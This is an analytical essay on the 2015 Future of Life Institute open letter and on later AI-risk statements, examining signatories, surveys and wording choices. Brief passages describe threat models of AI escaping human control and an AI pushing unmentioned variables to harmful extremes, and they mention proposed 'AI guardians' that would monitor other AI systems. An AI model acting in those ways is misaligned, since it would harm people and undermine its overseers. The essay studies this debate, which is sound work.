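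The next day Nick Bostrom discussed the letter's subject on American public radio, talking almost entirely about superintelligence. In the transcript, KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015), he says he doesn't think there is any danger right now. He worried that programmers could give a machine the goal of calculating digits of pi but had no idea how to give it the goal of maximising justice or love, and that with superintelligence people would need to get this right "on the first try".

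Walsh and Bostrom may not have differed much about dates. Thirty or forty years from 2015 is 2045 to 2055, and the median guess of the AI researchers in San Juan had been 2055. Bostrom agreed with his interviewer that children listening in the back of their parents' car might have to face such machines. Walsh saw the distance as a reason to deal with other problems first, while Bostrom saw it as time to prepare.

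Musk gave a shorter explanation. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, he said he signed because "AI safety is important".

Other signatories left little record of why they signed. A University of Washington news item about Ryan Calo, a law professor, and Daniel Weld, a computer scientist, quotes the letter at some length but doesn't quote either man. Calo had also given substantial input to the research priorities document, so his interest probably went beyond the letter's general sentiments. The item's writer attributes the letter's closing sentence to that document, which suggests that even a university press office confused the two texts.

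By April, FLI was presenting agreement as the main story. Russell, Tegmark and Eric Horvitz appeared together on the radio programme *Science Friday*, and Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, reports that all three stressed how much people agreed. Horvitz said that the press had placed him and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, at opposite poles of the argument, but that the two had talked for quite a while and agreed that these issues needed attention. "We shouldn't just march ahead in a carefree manner," he said, although he remained largely optimistic. Galef was writing for FLI, which wanted to show consensus, but Horvitz's words support his account. They don't suggest that either Horvitz or Gates had changed his mind about the size of the danger.

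### The deep learning researchers and MIRI

Several of the people FLI placed near the top of its list were soon playing down superintelligence in public. Dileep George, a co-founder of the start-up Vicarious, thought AI researchers were "a long way away" from building anything that should concern the general public, according to Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015). Yoshua Bengio told the magazine that people in his field were worried about fear-mongering. He thought it could turn away investors and students, and that "crazy people" who believed the claims might target researchers like him.

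In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), the reporter asked Scott Phoenix, who co-founded Vicarious with George, what the company was doing to guard against creating a superintelligence, and concluded from his reply that it was doing nothing. Phoenix had signed the letter, but he was not being inconsistent, because signing required little and did not commit him to such work.

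Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, was more willing to plan ahead. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post from May 2015, quotes him as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far away, "we still need to think about it". He wanted precautionary measures, guidelines and ethics panels, like the bioethics panels set up before genetic engineering was widely used. Bengio held a similar view a year after the letter. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, he told Knight (2016) that he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over, but agreed that people should discuss AI's eventual consequences.

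Signatories could hold very different views. Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI when he signed, later disagreed publicly with LeCun, another signatory. In February 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely, and that a machine would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable" to take over the world. He also jokingly proposed building a specialised AI to destroy the evil one.

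Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, ignored the joke and answered LeCun's other points. LeCun had said that any risk was at least a few decades away, and Muehlhauser replied that he and Bostrom had been saying this all along. He added that he didn't know anyone who was concerned about malevolent AI. To explain the real concern, he quoted Russell's mathematical argument that if a system is optimising a function of n variables, and its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often set the rest to extreme values.

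Suppose a self-driving car's software affects three things (n = 3), the arrival time, the passengers' comfort and the safety of pedestrians, but its objective includes only the arrival time (k = 1). Driving faster improves the arrival time, so the software will reduce comfort and safety as much as it can to arrive a few minutes earlier, even though nobody designed it to be malevolent.

LeCun and Muehlhauser therefore disagreed about what would make a machine dangerous, as well as how likely that was. Their disagreement affects which research is worth doing. If only a malevolent design could be a threat, engineers mostly need to avoid building one, but if an ordinary goal becomes dangerous in a capable enough machine, someone has to work out how to specify better goals.

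### A critic outside the list

No AI researcher seems to have published a refusal to sign. The closest thing is a 28 January essay by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. The Future of Life Institute does not list him among the prominent signatories, and his mention of "esteemed colleagues" who signed suggests that he had not, but he doesn't say whether anyone asked him to (Littman, 2015).

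He thought the signatories had signed to support avoiding the technology's potential pitfalls. The phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" looked harmless to them, but he complained that the press took phrases like it as an admission that researchers might be creating something uncontrollable. He also thought it implied that AI researchers were "asleep at the wheel", which he called simply untrue.

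Littman rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, partly because faster computers need increasingly expensive factories and partly because many of the problems we associate with intelligence are too hard for any known program to solve quickly. Selman doubted an intelligence explosion for a reason close to the second, but he helped with the letter, while Littman criticised the campaign behind it. A person's view of superintelligence was evidently a poor guide to whether he would sign. Despite his criticism, Littman ended by welcoming a discussion of how to make AI "robust and beneficial".

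### Etzioni in 2016

Oren Etzioni is the clearest example of the agreement's limits. He signed the letter, then spent nearly two years arguing with some of the other signatories. He had not changed his mind, since he had already dismissed the "dystopian vision" of AI a month before signing, as the University of Washington reported at the time. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) also reports that he called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

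In 2016 Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked the fellows of AAAI when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of them (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon, so few experts could regard superintelligence as a threat.

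Stuart Russell, the first name on the 2015 letter, was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell objected that Etzioni had completely misconstrued his answer and had not asked anyone about a threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by the same logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. That figure includes outcomes that were only "on balance bad", so it doesn't show how many of them feared extinction, but Etzioni's survey didn't measure fear at all.

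Etzioni's views were milder than his headline. That autumn he told Scientific American, in *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, that it was "absolutely" possible that AI could doom the human race over a thousand years or an indefinite future, but he didn't want this to distract people from concerns about jobs and weapons. He was also asking researchers to build "AI guardians", programs that would monitor other AI systems, such as one that processes loans, to keep them legal and ethical as they changed. By almost any definition, this is research on making AI robust and beneficial. Etzioni had kept to everything he signed in 2015, but he was also telling the public that the experts weren't worried. Russell, who had signed the same text, thought this was badly wrong.

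### Was the agreement empty?

These disputes support the criticism that the letter's drafters found words people could agree on without changing what those people believed. Tilli and Selman would have described the pitfalls quite differently. LeCun and Muehlhauser disagreed about what kind of machine would be dangerous, and Etzioni and Russell argued in public about whether experts saw a threat at all.

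The reply is that the signers asked only for research, and agreed about that. Slate Star Codex makes roughly this argument about the field as a whole. According to the post, sceptics and believers both think that a few bright people should start on the preliminary parts of the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, but they differ in which point they stress. The post quotes Horvitz, whom the press often presented as a leading sceptic, telling an interviewer that the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance of trouble was small.

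I think a fair judge would accept most of this reply. Selman's "few people" and LeCun's precautionary measures are real, if modest, support for work on long-term problems, and they offered it in their own words. Agreement on such work was not automatic. Kaufman, in *Conversation with Michael Littman*, records that Littman expected machines to eventually be as smart as humans but did not think research on long-term AI risk was valuable.

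However, Littman had welcomed discussion of "robust and beneficial" AI in 2015 and could probably have accepted most of the letter, so a signature alone is not good evidence of support for long-term research. That support has to be judged from what people said separately, and most of the 8,000 signers left no recorded comments.

The reply is also weak on how much research the signers wanted. They recommended "expanded research" when very few people were working on the long-term problems, so almost any increase would count. If only five people are working on controlling superintelligence, a sceptic who thinks ten should and a believer who thinks a thousand should can both sign the same letter. They start to disagree when somebody proposes hiring an eleventh. Slate Star Codex concedes that there were "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act", which depended partly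 on whether machines might improve too suddenly for people to prepare once the problem became obvious.

This was probably enough agreement for a letter whose immediate aim was to get research started. But the signatures became misleading when people used them as evidence that AI researchers did, or did not, believe the danger was serious.

### The headlines

Many reporters did that within a day. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), published on 12 January, describes the signers as pledging to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control, although they had pledged nothing and did not mention coordination. BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* is a fairly sober summary under a false headline, but it ends with Hawking's warning from December that AI could "spell the end of the human race".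 Two weeks later, GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) was sceptical about superintelligence but still described the signers as "urging us to slow down". The blogger af334 (2015) reposted a news story with a more accurate headline, *Experts including Elon Musk call for research to avoid AI 'pitfalls'*, which kept the letter's own word, "pitfalls".

Popular Science attacked the CNET and BBC stories for not quoting anyone who had worked on the letter. Its reporter called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused journalists of lying to their readers. Galef put this article first in FLI's list of sample coverage, which also included the BBC and CNET. When Musk announced his gift, he said in a video that one could construct scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. In a correction about FLI's aims, the Popular Science reporter wondered whether he had underestimated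 "just how panicked Elon Musk is". He had read the letter more carefully than the other reporters, but it had misled him about the people who published it.

The letter's mild wording did not prevent alarming coverage, and it's hard to see how any wording could have. The alarm in the BBC story came from an interview Hawking had given a month earlier, and reporters could add similar material to any text that he or Musk had signed. Leaving those two names off the list of signatories might have calmed the headlines more than softening the wording further.

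The wording did give the other signatories some protection. Anyone who read the letter could see that they had not promised to limit research, and Selman could tell a reporter that superintelligence was not a big worry without contradicting a text he had helped with. If the letter had included the 2014 op-ed's line about the last event in human history, CNET's headline would have been nearly fair, and Walsh and Etzioni would have had to explain why they had signed it.

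This protection depended on people reading the letter, so it probably worked better with colleagues than with the public. Even Littman, who disliked FLI's cause and the effect of the letter's wording, blamed the press for the misreading and was polite about the researchers who had signed.

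## Was mild wording needed to win signatures in 2015?

On the day of the letter's release, CSER counted more than 70 "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" among its signers. When AI Magazine printed the letter that winter, an editor's note listed nearly 7,000 signers. The Future of Life Institute page now has "over 8,000" in its text and 11,251 on the counter above it, so most signers signed in the first year.

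### How many signers were AI researchers?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many signers of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter were AI researchers. AI Magazine's editor wrote that the signers included "many AAAI Fellows", as well as filmmakers, artists and health-care professionals, but didn't give the number of Fellows. FLI's checks only confirm that a signature is genuine. Going by job titles, a little over half of the 112 early signatories listed in the magazine worked in AI research or for AI companies, including all of the first 35. The thousands who signed later, many of them presumably through Musk's tweet, were probably a more mixed group.

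FLI did count researchers separately from other signatories for two later texts. The figures below come from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) and the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*.

| Text | AI and robotics researchers | Other signers | Researchers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter against autonomous weapons, July 2015 | 2,981 | 17,190 | 15% |
| Asilomar Principles, January 2017 | 1,797 | 3,923 | 31% |

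If the January letter's share was between these two, about 1,200 to 2,500 of its 8,000 signers were AI researchers, but this is only a guess. FLI stated that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed its two open letters of 2015. That is safe to accept for the two letters together, but less certain for the January letter alone.

### Why the total can't settle it

The organisers seem to have believed that a more alarming letter would have lost the support of AI researchers. A proper test would have required sending the mild text to half of a group of researchers and a stronger text to the other half. Nobody did this, so we cannot tell from the 8,000 signatures whether a stronger letter would have received 2,000 or 20,000.

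The Puerto Rico meeting is a slightly better test, because the number of people there is known. At least 64 of the 79 people in the conference photograph signed early. A stronger text could have gained at most 15 more signatures from this group and could have lost dozens, so the organisers had good reason to be cautious with them. But most AI researchers were not at the meeting, and many of them had not signed the mild letter, so a stronger text could have gained more signatures among them.

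FLI's own claims about the letter's influence don't separate the effect of its wording either, because they group this mild letter with another from 2015 that was not mild. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) says both letters were cited in White House reports on AI and helped make AI safety mainstream. The institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) also presents the two together, as the work of "tens of thousands" of supporters.

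### The autonomous weapons letter

Russell and Toby Walsh announced the second letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015, six months after the first. FLI hosted the letter and checked the signatures, and Tegmark was again the contact for questions.

Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) used much stronger language than the letter on robust and beneficial AI. Its signers write that weapons able to choose and attack targets without a human are feasible "within years, not decades". They warn that these weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators, and warlords who want to carry out ethnic cleansing. They ask for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

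AI researchers quickly signed the open letter on autonomous weapons. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reports over 1,000 signatories from AI and robotics at the launch on 28 July. A day later, Tegmark (2015) reported over 1,700 in *Open letter on AI weapons*, plus more than 11,000 other people. The signatories included 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations. Portside's reprint of the letter, *Autonomous Weapons*, lists Eric Horvitz and Tom Mitchell among the first names, and Stop Killer Robots lists Demis Hassabis. All three had signed the January letter.

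So AI researchers, including some very eminent ones, were willing to sign an alarming text that demanded a ban. This rules out the simplest argument for mild wording, that people in the field would not sign anything frightening.

The weapons letter doesn't show that AI researchers would have signed a frightening text about superintelligence, because it put the blame on other people. Its signers said that most people in AI don't want to build such weapons and worry that someone else will "tarnish their field" with them. A researcher who worked on machine translation could sign it and carry on with her work. A letter warning that AI might escape human control would have implied that her own field's success could be the danger.

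The weapons letter also didn't depend on a disputed forecast. Anyone could see how a cheap flying robot with a gun might kill people, while the argument about superintelligence depended on machines that many researchers thought were decades away or impossible. The drafters also limited their request by excluding cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, and by using the word "offensive", which left room for defensive systems.

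One of their arguments is that AI weapons could create "a major public backlash against AI that curtails its future societal benefits". In 2014, Horvitz had feared that frightened people would slow down AI research, which was a reason to speak gently. Here they used the same fear as a reason to demand a ban, and Horvitz signed.

The mild January letter may have made the strong July one possible. In January FLI was a little-known volunteer group, but by July it had a successful conference, $10 million from Musk and a list of thousands of supporters. But researchers' opinions of killer robots are unlikely to have changed much in six months, so many of them would probably have signed a text like the July letter in January if someone they trusted had asked.

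### The economists' letter

A group of technologists and economists released the *Open Letter on the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues, 2015) on 4 June 2015 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Economy Open Letter*, 2016). The Future of Life Institute describes it as inspired by the Puerto Rico meeting and the January letter. Three of its 16 authors (Erik Brynjolfsson, James Manyika and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman) had also signed the January letter.

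The economists' letter came about in a similar way to the AI letter. Wladawsky-Berger (2015), who received an email from Brynjolfsson, recounts that a small group wrote the text and then invited others to support it. But the economists were willing to name a harm, and the email mentioned stagnant wages for the median worker. They recommended policy changes on education, infrastructure, entrepreneurship, trade and immigration. One of the drafters wrote in *Technology is Good Economic News, Not an Enemy* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2015) that advocating policies was one of their main goals.

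This is weak evidence about AI researchers, because the drafters were mostly executives, entrepreneurs, investors and economists. The policies were also fairly conventional, and few people in technology would refuse to sign a letter because it favoured better schools. It does show that some people who had accepted the January letter's general wording would also accept something more specific. But specific claims gave readers more to disagree with. In the first comment under Digitopoly's copy, *Open Letter on the Digital Economy* (2015), a reader wrote that they saw little evidence that digital technology had raised the average rate of growth.

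### The Asilomar Principles

The Asilomar Principles are the closest comparison in subject matter. FLI held its second conference on 5–8 January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. More than 100 people attended, and this time FLI found out what they would accept before asking them to sign.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were chosen. The organisers reviewed reports on AI's opportunities and threats, compiled a long list of opinions and condensed it into draft principles. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added some and rewrote others, in several cases producing competing versions of the same principle. The institute then asked all the attendees how much they supported each version,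 and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

This was hard, partly because AI researchers were not used to agreeing on standards. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, called it "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity", according to Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*.

Unlike the January letter, Principle 21 says that risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be subject to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", as quoted in a resolution on LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation. Principle 20 says that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth".

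These are much stronger words than "pitfalls", but the phrase "expected impact" makes principle 21 much easier to accept. The expected impact of a disaster is its size multiplied by its probability. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody expects 7,500 deaths on average, while someone who puts the chance at 5% expects 375 million. Both can support a "commensurate" effort, although they would disagree enormously about its size. So principle 21 is consensus wording too, because its drafters named existential risk without taking a position on how likely it was.

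The January drafters could have recommended research on all the risks of AI, "including any risk that very capable systems escape human control", and left each signer to decide how large that risk was.

Some sceptics would have disliked it. Daniel Weld, who had signed the January letter, also signed the principles, but the Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying of principle 19, "this principle bothers me". He thought it implied an immediate danger of superhuman AI, which would distract people from job losses and terrorism. Yet the principle only advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, and it contains no frightening words. Weld's example suggests that a sceptic may find very mild language alarmist and still sign.

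Others also signed both. The same article quotes nine AI researchers who had signed the principles, and six of them (Weld, Walsh, Yoshua Bengio, Francesca Rossi, Guruduth Banavar and Roman Yampolskiy) are on FLI's list of prominent signatories from 2015. FLI chose whom to quote, so the nine are not a random sample, but they include people whose names FLI had been keen to display.

There are two problems with applying this to 2015. First, Tegmark, who knew both groups well, thought the Puerto Rico participants could not have adopted the principles, but his opinion was about the whole list of 23 and doesn't settle whether they would have accepted one careful sentence. Second, the people at Asilomar were a selected group. Two critics, Blue and Hogan, call for closer scrutiny of the principles, noting that people often cite the Asilomar model, first developed for biotechnology, as a way to promote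 expert consensus and contain public controversy. A conference designed to find agreement among invited guests will probably find some, so the support of ninety per cent of the people there doesn't show that ninety per cent of AI researchers agreed.

### What researchers said in surveys

Surveys reach people who would never go to such a conference. Before drafting the letter, the organisers could have known about one survey that Dafoe and Russell later cited against Etzioni. In May 2013, for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked the 100 most cited living authors in AI how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be if machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 29 who replied gave, on average, a 13% chance that the effect would be bad on balance and an 8% chance of an existential catastrophe. With so few replies,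 an average of 8% could mean that most were slightly worried, or that a handful were very worried and the others not at all.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger survey, run in May and June 2016. It went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the subject, which makes it less likely that worried people were especially keen to reply.

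The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would have an "extremely bad" effect, with human extinction as the example. So at least half of them would not have called the danger negligible. The question may have inflated the figure a little, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes and may have put a token number beside each. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a longer report on the same survey, says the result could be a misuse of small probabilities. The median also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. When AI Impacts repeated the question six years later, the median was still 5%, but a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

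Grace and colleagues also found that 48% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, while 12% wanted a lower one. This is closer to support for the letter FLI published than for a stronger one, because the questionnaire defined safety research broadly and long-term existential risk was only one of its four examples. Someone who only wanted machine learning systems to be easier to understand could have answered "more". Another 41% thought the existing priority was about right, so even the January letter's modest recommendation might not have won a majority of the field. By 2016, though, there was more of this research, partly because of Musk's grants, so respondents may have been more satisfied with its priority than they would have been when the letter was published.

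The survey's questions about Russell's argument are more useful here. Respondents read an excerpt from his argument about capable machines with slightly wrong goals and answered as follows.

| Is this an important problem? | Share |
|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% |
| Not an important problem | 19% |
| Moderately important | 31% |
| Very important | 34% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% |

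So 70% thought the problem was at least moderately important. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *SSC Journal Club* charitably takes this to mean that researchers found major problems with machines' goals plausible, but saw little point in working on them yet.

If that is right, a sentence about the danger might have lost the letter fewer signatures than a sentence about urgency. Many researchers would have accepted that a very capable machine with the wrong goal could do serious harm, but fewer would have agreed that preventing this was urgent in 2015. Some of them may have found the letter's claim that its research was "timely" harder to accept than they would have found a stronger word in place of "pitfalls", though the claim also covered near-term work such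 as making self-driving cars reliable.

An open letter doesn't need support from a majority of researchers. If 5% of the 1,634 researchers thought Russell's problem was among the most important in the field, that is about 80 people, roughly as many as had signed the January letter when it was released. Including everyone who called it very important brings the number to over 600. Not all of them would have publicly signed what they had said in a confidential survey. But the survey covered authors at only two conferences, so a respectable number of AI researchers would probably have signed a considerably stronger letter.

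### Helped, or was necessary?

The organisers wanted particular people to sign, as well as a respectable number, and the surveys are less informative about those people. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues averaged about 2,700 citations, while a random sample of non-respondents averaged about 4,500. The AAAI fellows who answered Etzioni's 2016 survey were more like the people FLI wanted, and a quarter of them thought superintelligence would never arrive. If the letter had assumed superintelligence was coming, signing it would have meant endorsing a claim those fellows thought was false.

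The eminent signatories' later actions give more reason to think a stronger text could have won their signatures. At least eight of the first 20 people on the January list, including Russell, Horvitz, Hassabis and Bengio, later signed the weapons letter or the Asilomar Principles. But up to 12 may not have signed either, and the eight might not have signed something equally strong in January 2015.

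Mild wording probably helped. Some researchers rejected the whole idea of superintelligence and others resented the alarm about it, so a text that avoided the subject gave them less reason to refuse. How much it helped depends on the alternative. Repeating the 2014 op-ed's line about the last event in human history would probably have put off several prominent signatories, while a careful reference to the possible loss of human control might have put off very few.

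It is harder to believe that any letter with stronger wording would have failed. Enough AI researchers took the problem seriously to fill a list of 70, and in May 2015 Slate Star Codex compiled a list of prestigious AI researchers who had already made strong public statements about superintelligence or its risks. A stronger letter might have attracted fewer sceptics, and FLI wanted the sceptics. The most important question is whether Horvitz, Peter Norvig and Etzioni would still have signed, and nobody seems to have asked them.

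## Did stronger wording lose researchers later?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave up mild wording in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens by warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Two more strongly worded texts followed: a one-sentence statement about extinction from another nonprofit that May, and a call from FLI in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. Several of the most eminent signers of the 2015 letter signed at least one of these texts.

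### The pause letter

The pause letter says AI laboratories are "locked in an out-of-control race" to build minds that not even their creators can reliably control. It asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It calls on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories don't act quickly. A little of the 2015 recommendation survives near the end, in a list of eight ways research should improve existing systems. The list includes "robust", in fifth place, but not "beneficial".

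Bloomberg Businessweek compared the two letters that April. It called the tone of the 2015 documents "predominantly upbeat" and the new letter "well, different". It also credited the older letter with laying out "some potentially disruptive consequences", but those are in the research priorities document, not the letter.

Anthony Aguirre, who had been in Puerto Rico, also helped draft the 2023 letter. His remark to the magazine that in 2015 there weren't yet "giant companies competing with one another" helps explain both the new request and the new tone. More research does little for a company that knows it should slow down but would lose ground to its rivals if it did. Such a company might welcome a pause that bound everyone. FLI made a similar argument in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying it believed the laboratories themselves would like a pause.

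Aguirre was describing how circumstances had changed, and he didn't call the 2015 wording a mistake. The magazine was more critical, writing that in hindsight the risk of self-interested companies dominating the field "seems obvious". It also pointed out that nobody in 2015 had mentioned misinformation on an industrial scale, which the 2023 signers ask about in their first question.

FLI has said much more clearly who wrote this letter than who wrote the 2015 one. FLI staff wrote it in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, other experts and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories had no part in writing it and learned of it when FLI asked them to sign. FLI added that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent", and that this was OK.

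The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts 31,810 signatures on the pause letter, nearly three times as many as on the 2015 letter. The early list was unreliable because people shared the letter before FLI was ready and somebody added false names, including Yann LeCun's, which FLI removed after he denied signing.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the genuine signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies either.

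Some contributors disagreed strongly with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who had also signed in 2015, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, was more typical. He concluded that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

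This weakens the assumption, which drafters of consensus statements tend to make, that a person who objects to one sentence will refuse to sign. Vardi signed despite objecting to nearly every sentence. But Struckman and Kupiec heard only from people who had signed, and from only about a quarter of those they wrote to. A drafter in 2015 would have worried most about researchers who refused to sign because of the wording, and the study includes none of them.

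### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signers say that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They used a more frightening word, "extinction", and asked for no particular action.

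CAIS explained in a short preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. It wanted to "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that they would know about one another. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the sentence, expresses the hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. Tegmark had similarly hoped that researchers at the Puerto Rico meeting would realise they were not alone. FLI pursued this aim in 2015 with a letter that contained no frightening words, whereas CAIS asked people to sign a sentence containing the word "extinction".

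Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, told Fortune that the text was so short because the core message can get lost in a longer statement and "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). He hoped that others would think about policies afterwards. So Hendrycks was also trying not to lose signatures, but he did this by cutting the details while keeping the danger. The sentence gives no date, no probability and no account of how AI might kill everybody, so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can sign it if they think the chance is large enough to deserve this much attention.

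Meyer was suspicious of this. He thought the lack of detail strongly appealed to people such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it.

At least nine of the first 20 people on FLI's 2015 list also appear on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories to its one-sentence statement, which compared AI with nuclear war. They include Eric Horvitz and Peter Norvig, two of the sceptical or establishment figures whom a stronger letter might have lost in 2015. Bart Selman also signed the statement, eight years after telling Popular Science that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us".

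### A prohibition with two conditions

FLI released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. They name no danger in the statement itself, but an introductory paragraph, which the blogger Zvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists concerns ending with "potential human extinction". The statement's wording is therefore fairly calm and its request enormous, roughly the reverse of CAIS's sentence.

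FLI wrote and circulated the statement, as *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) reported on the day of its release. FLI has said little about how it chose the words. The introduction calls the statement "succinct" and says it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so FLI had evidently adopted CAIS's reasoning.

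Tegmark and Russell, who had written the research priorities document together ten years earlier, described even this short statement in nearly opposite ways. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Tegmark as saying that "experts want to ban it". It also quotes Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and that it simply requires adequate safety measures.

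The conditions also drew an objection that their drafters may not have expected. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called the statement counterproductive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed it, assumed that the drafters had added the part about proving safety to make the text more acceptable to people like Ball. Ball said he disliked that part because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. He said he would have "remained silent" about a statement that people should never build superintelligence. Zvi doubted Ball's prediction of his own reaction. Even so, the exchange suggests that the milder of two texts doesn't always attract more people.

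### Who signed again

The table shows whether 12 prominent signatories of the 2015 letter also signed the three later texts. A dash means there is no confirmed signature, not necessarily that the person refused to sign.

| 2015 signatory | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
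| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | No | Yes | – |
| Shane Legg | – | Yes | – |
| Eric Horvitz | – | Yes | – |
| Bart Selman | – | Yes | – |
| Peter Norvig | – | Yes | – |
| Steve Wozniak | Yes | Not at release | Yes |
| Yann LeCun | No | Not at release | – |
| Tom Dietterich | – | – | – |
| Oren Etzioni | – | – | – |

The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement make the best comparison, because they came out about two months apart and AI had hardly changed in between. Both were alarming, but only the pause letter asked for something that would set back AI labs' work. Hassabis and Altman signed only the extinction statement. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The request seems to have put these two off more than the alarming language did.

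A pause would have interrupted the main business of Altman's and Hassabis's companies but had little effect on Russell's research group at Berkeley. This difference probably matters for the superintelligence statement too. The Future of Life Institute reports in its newsletter that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but the company executives it names are Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang. It would surely have mentioned Hassabis or Altman if either had signed.

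Other cases fit less neatly. Hinton also signed only the second of the 2023 texts, but he worked at Google until that spring and, according to Meyer, had held back from criticising any company while he was there. Elon Musk and Wozniak both signed the pause letter, according to Kahn (2023), but neither was on the extinction statement when CAIS released it. CAIS may not have asked them, or they may have thought that a sentence without a request was pointless. The pause letter was also much longer, which gave people more to disagree with, regardless of what it asked for. Zvi, for example, refused to sign it because he thought it "deeply flawed", then signed the other two.

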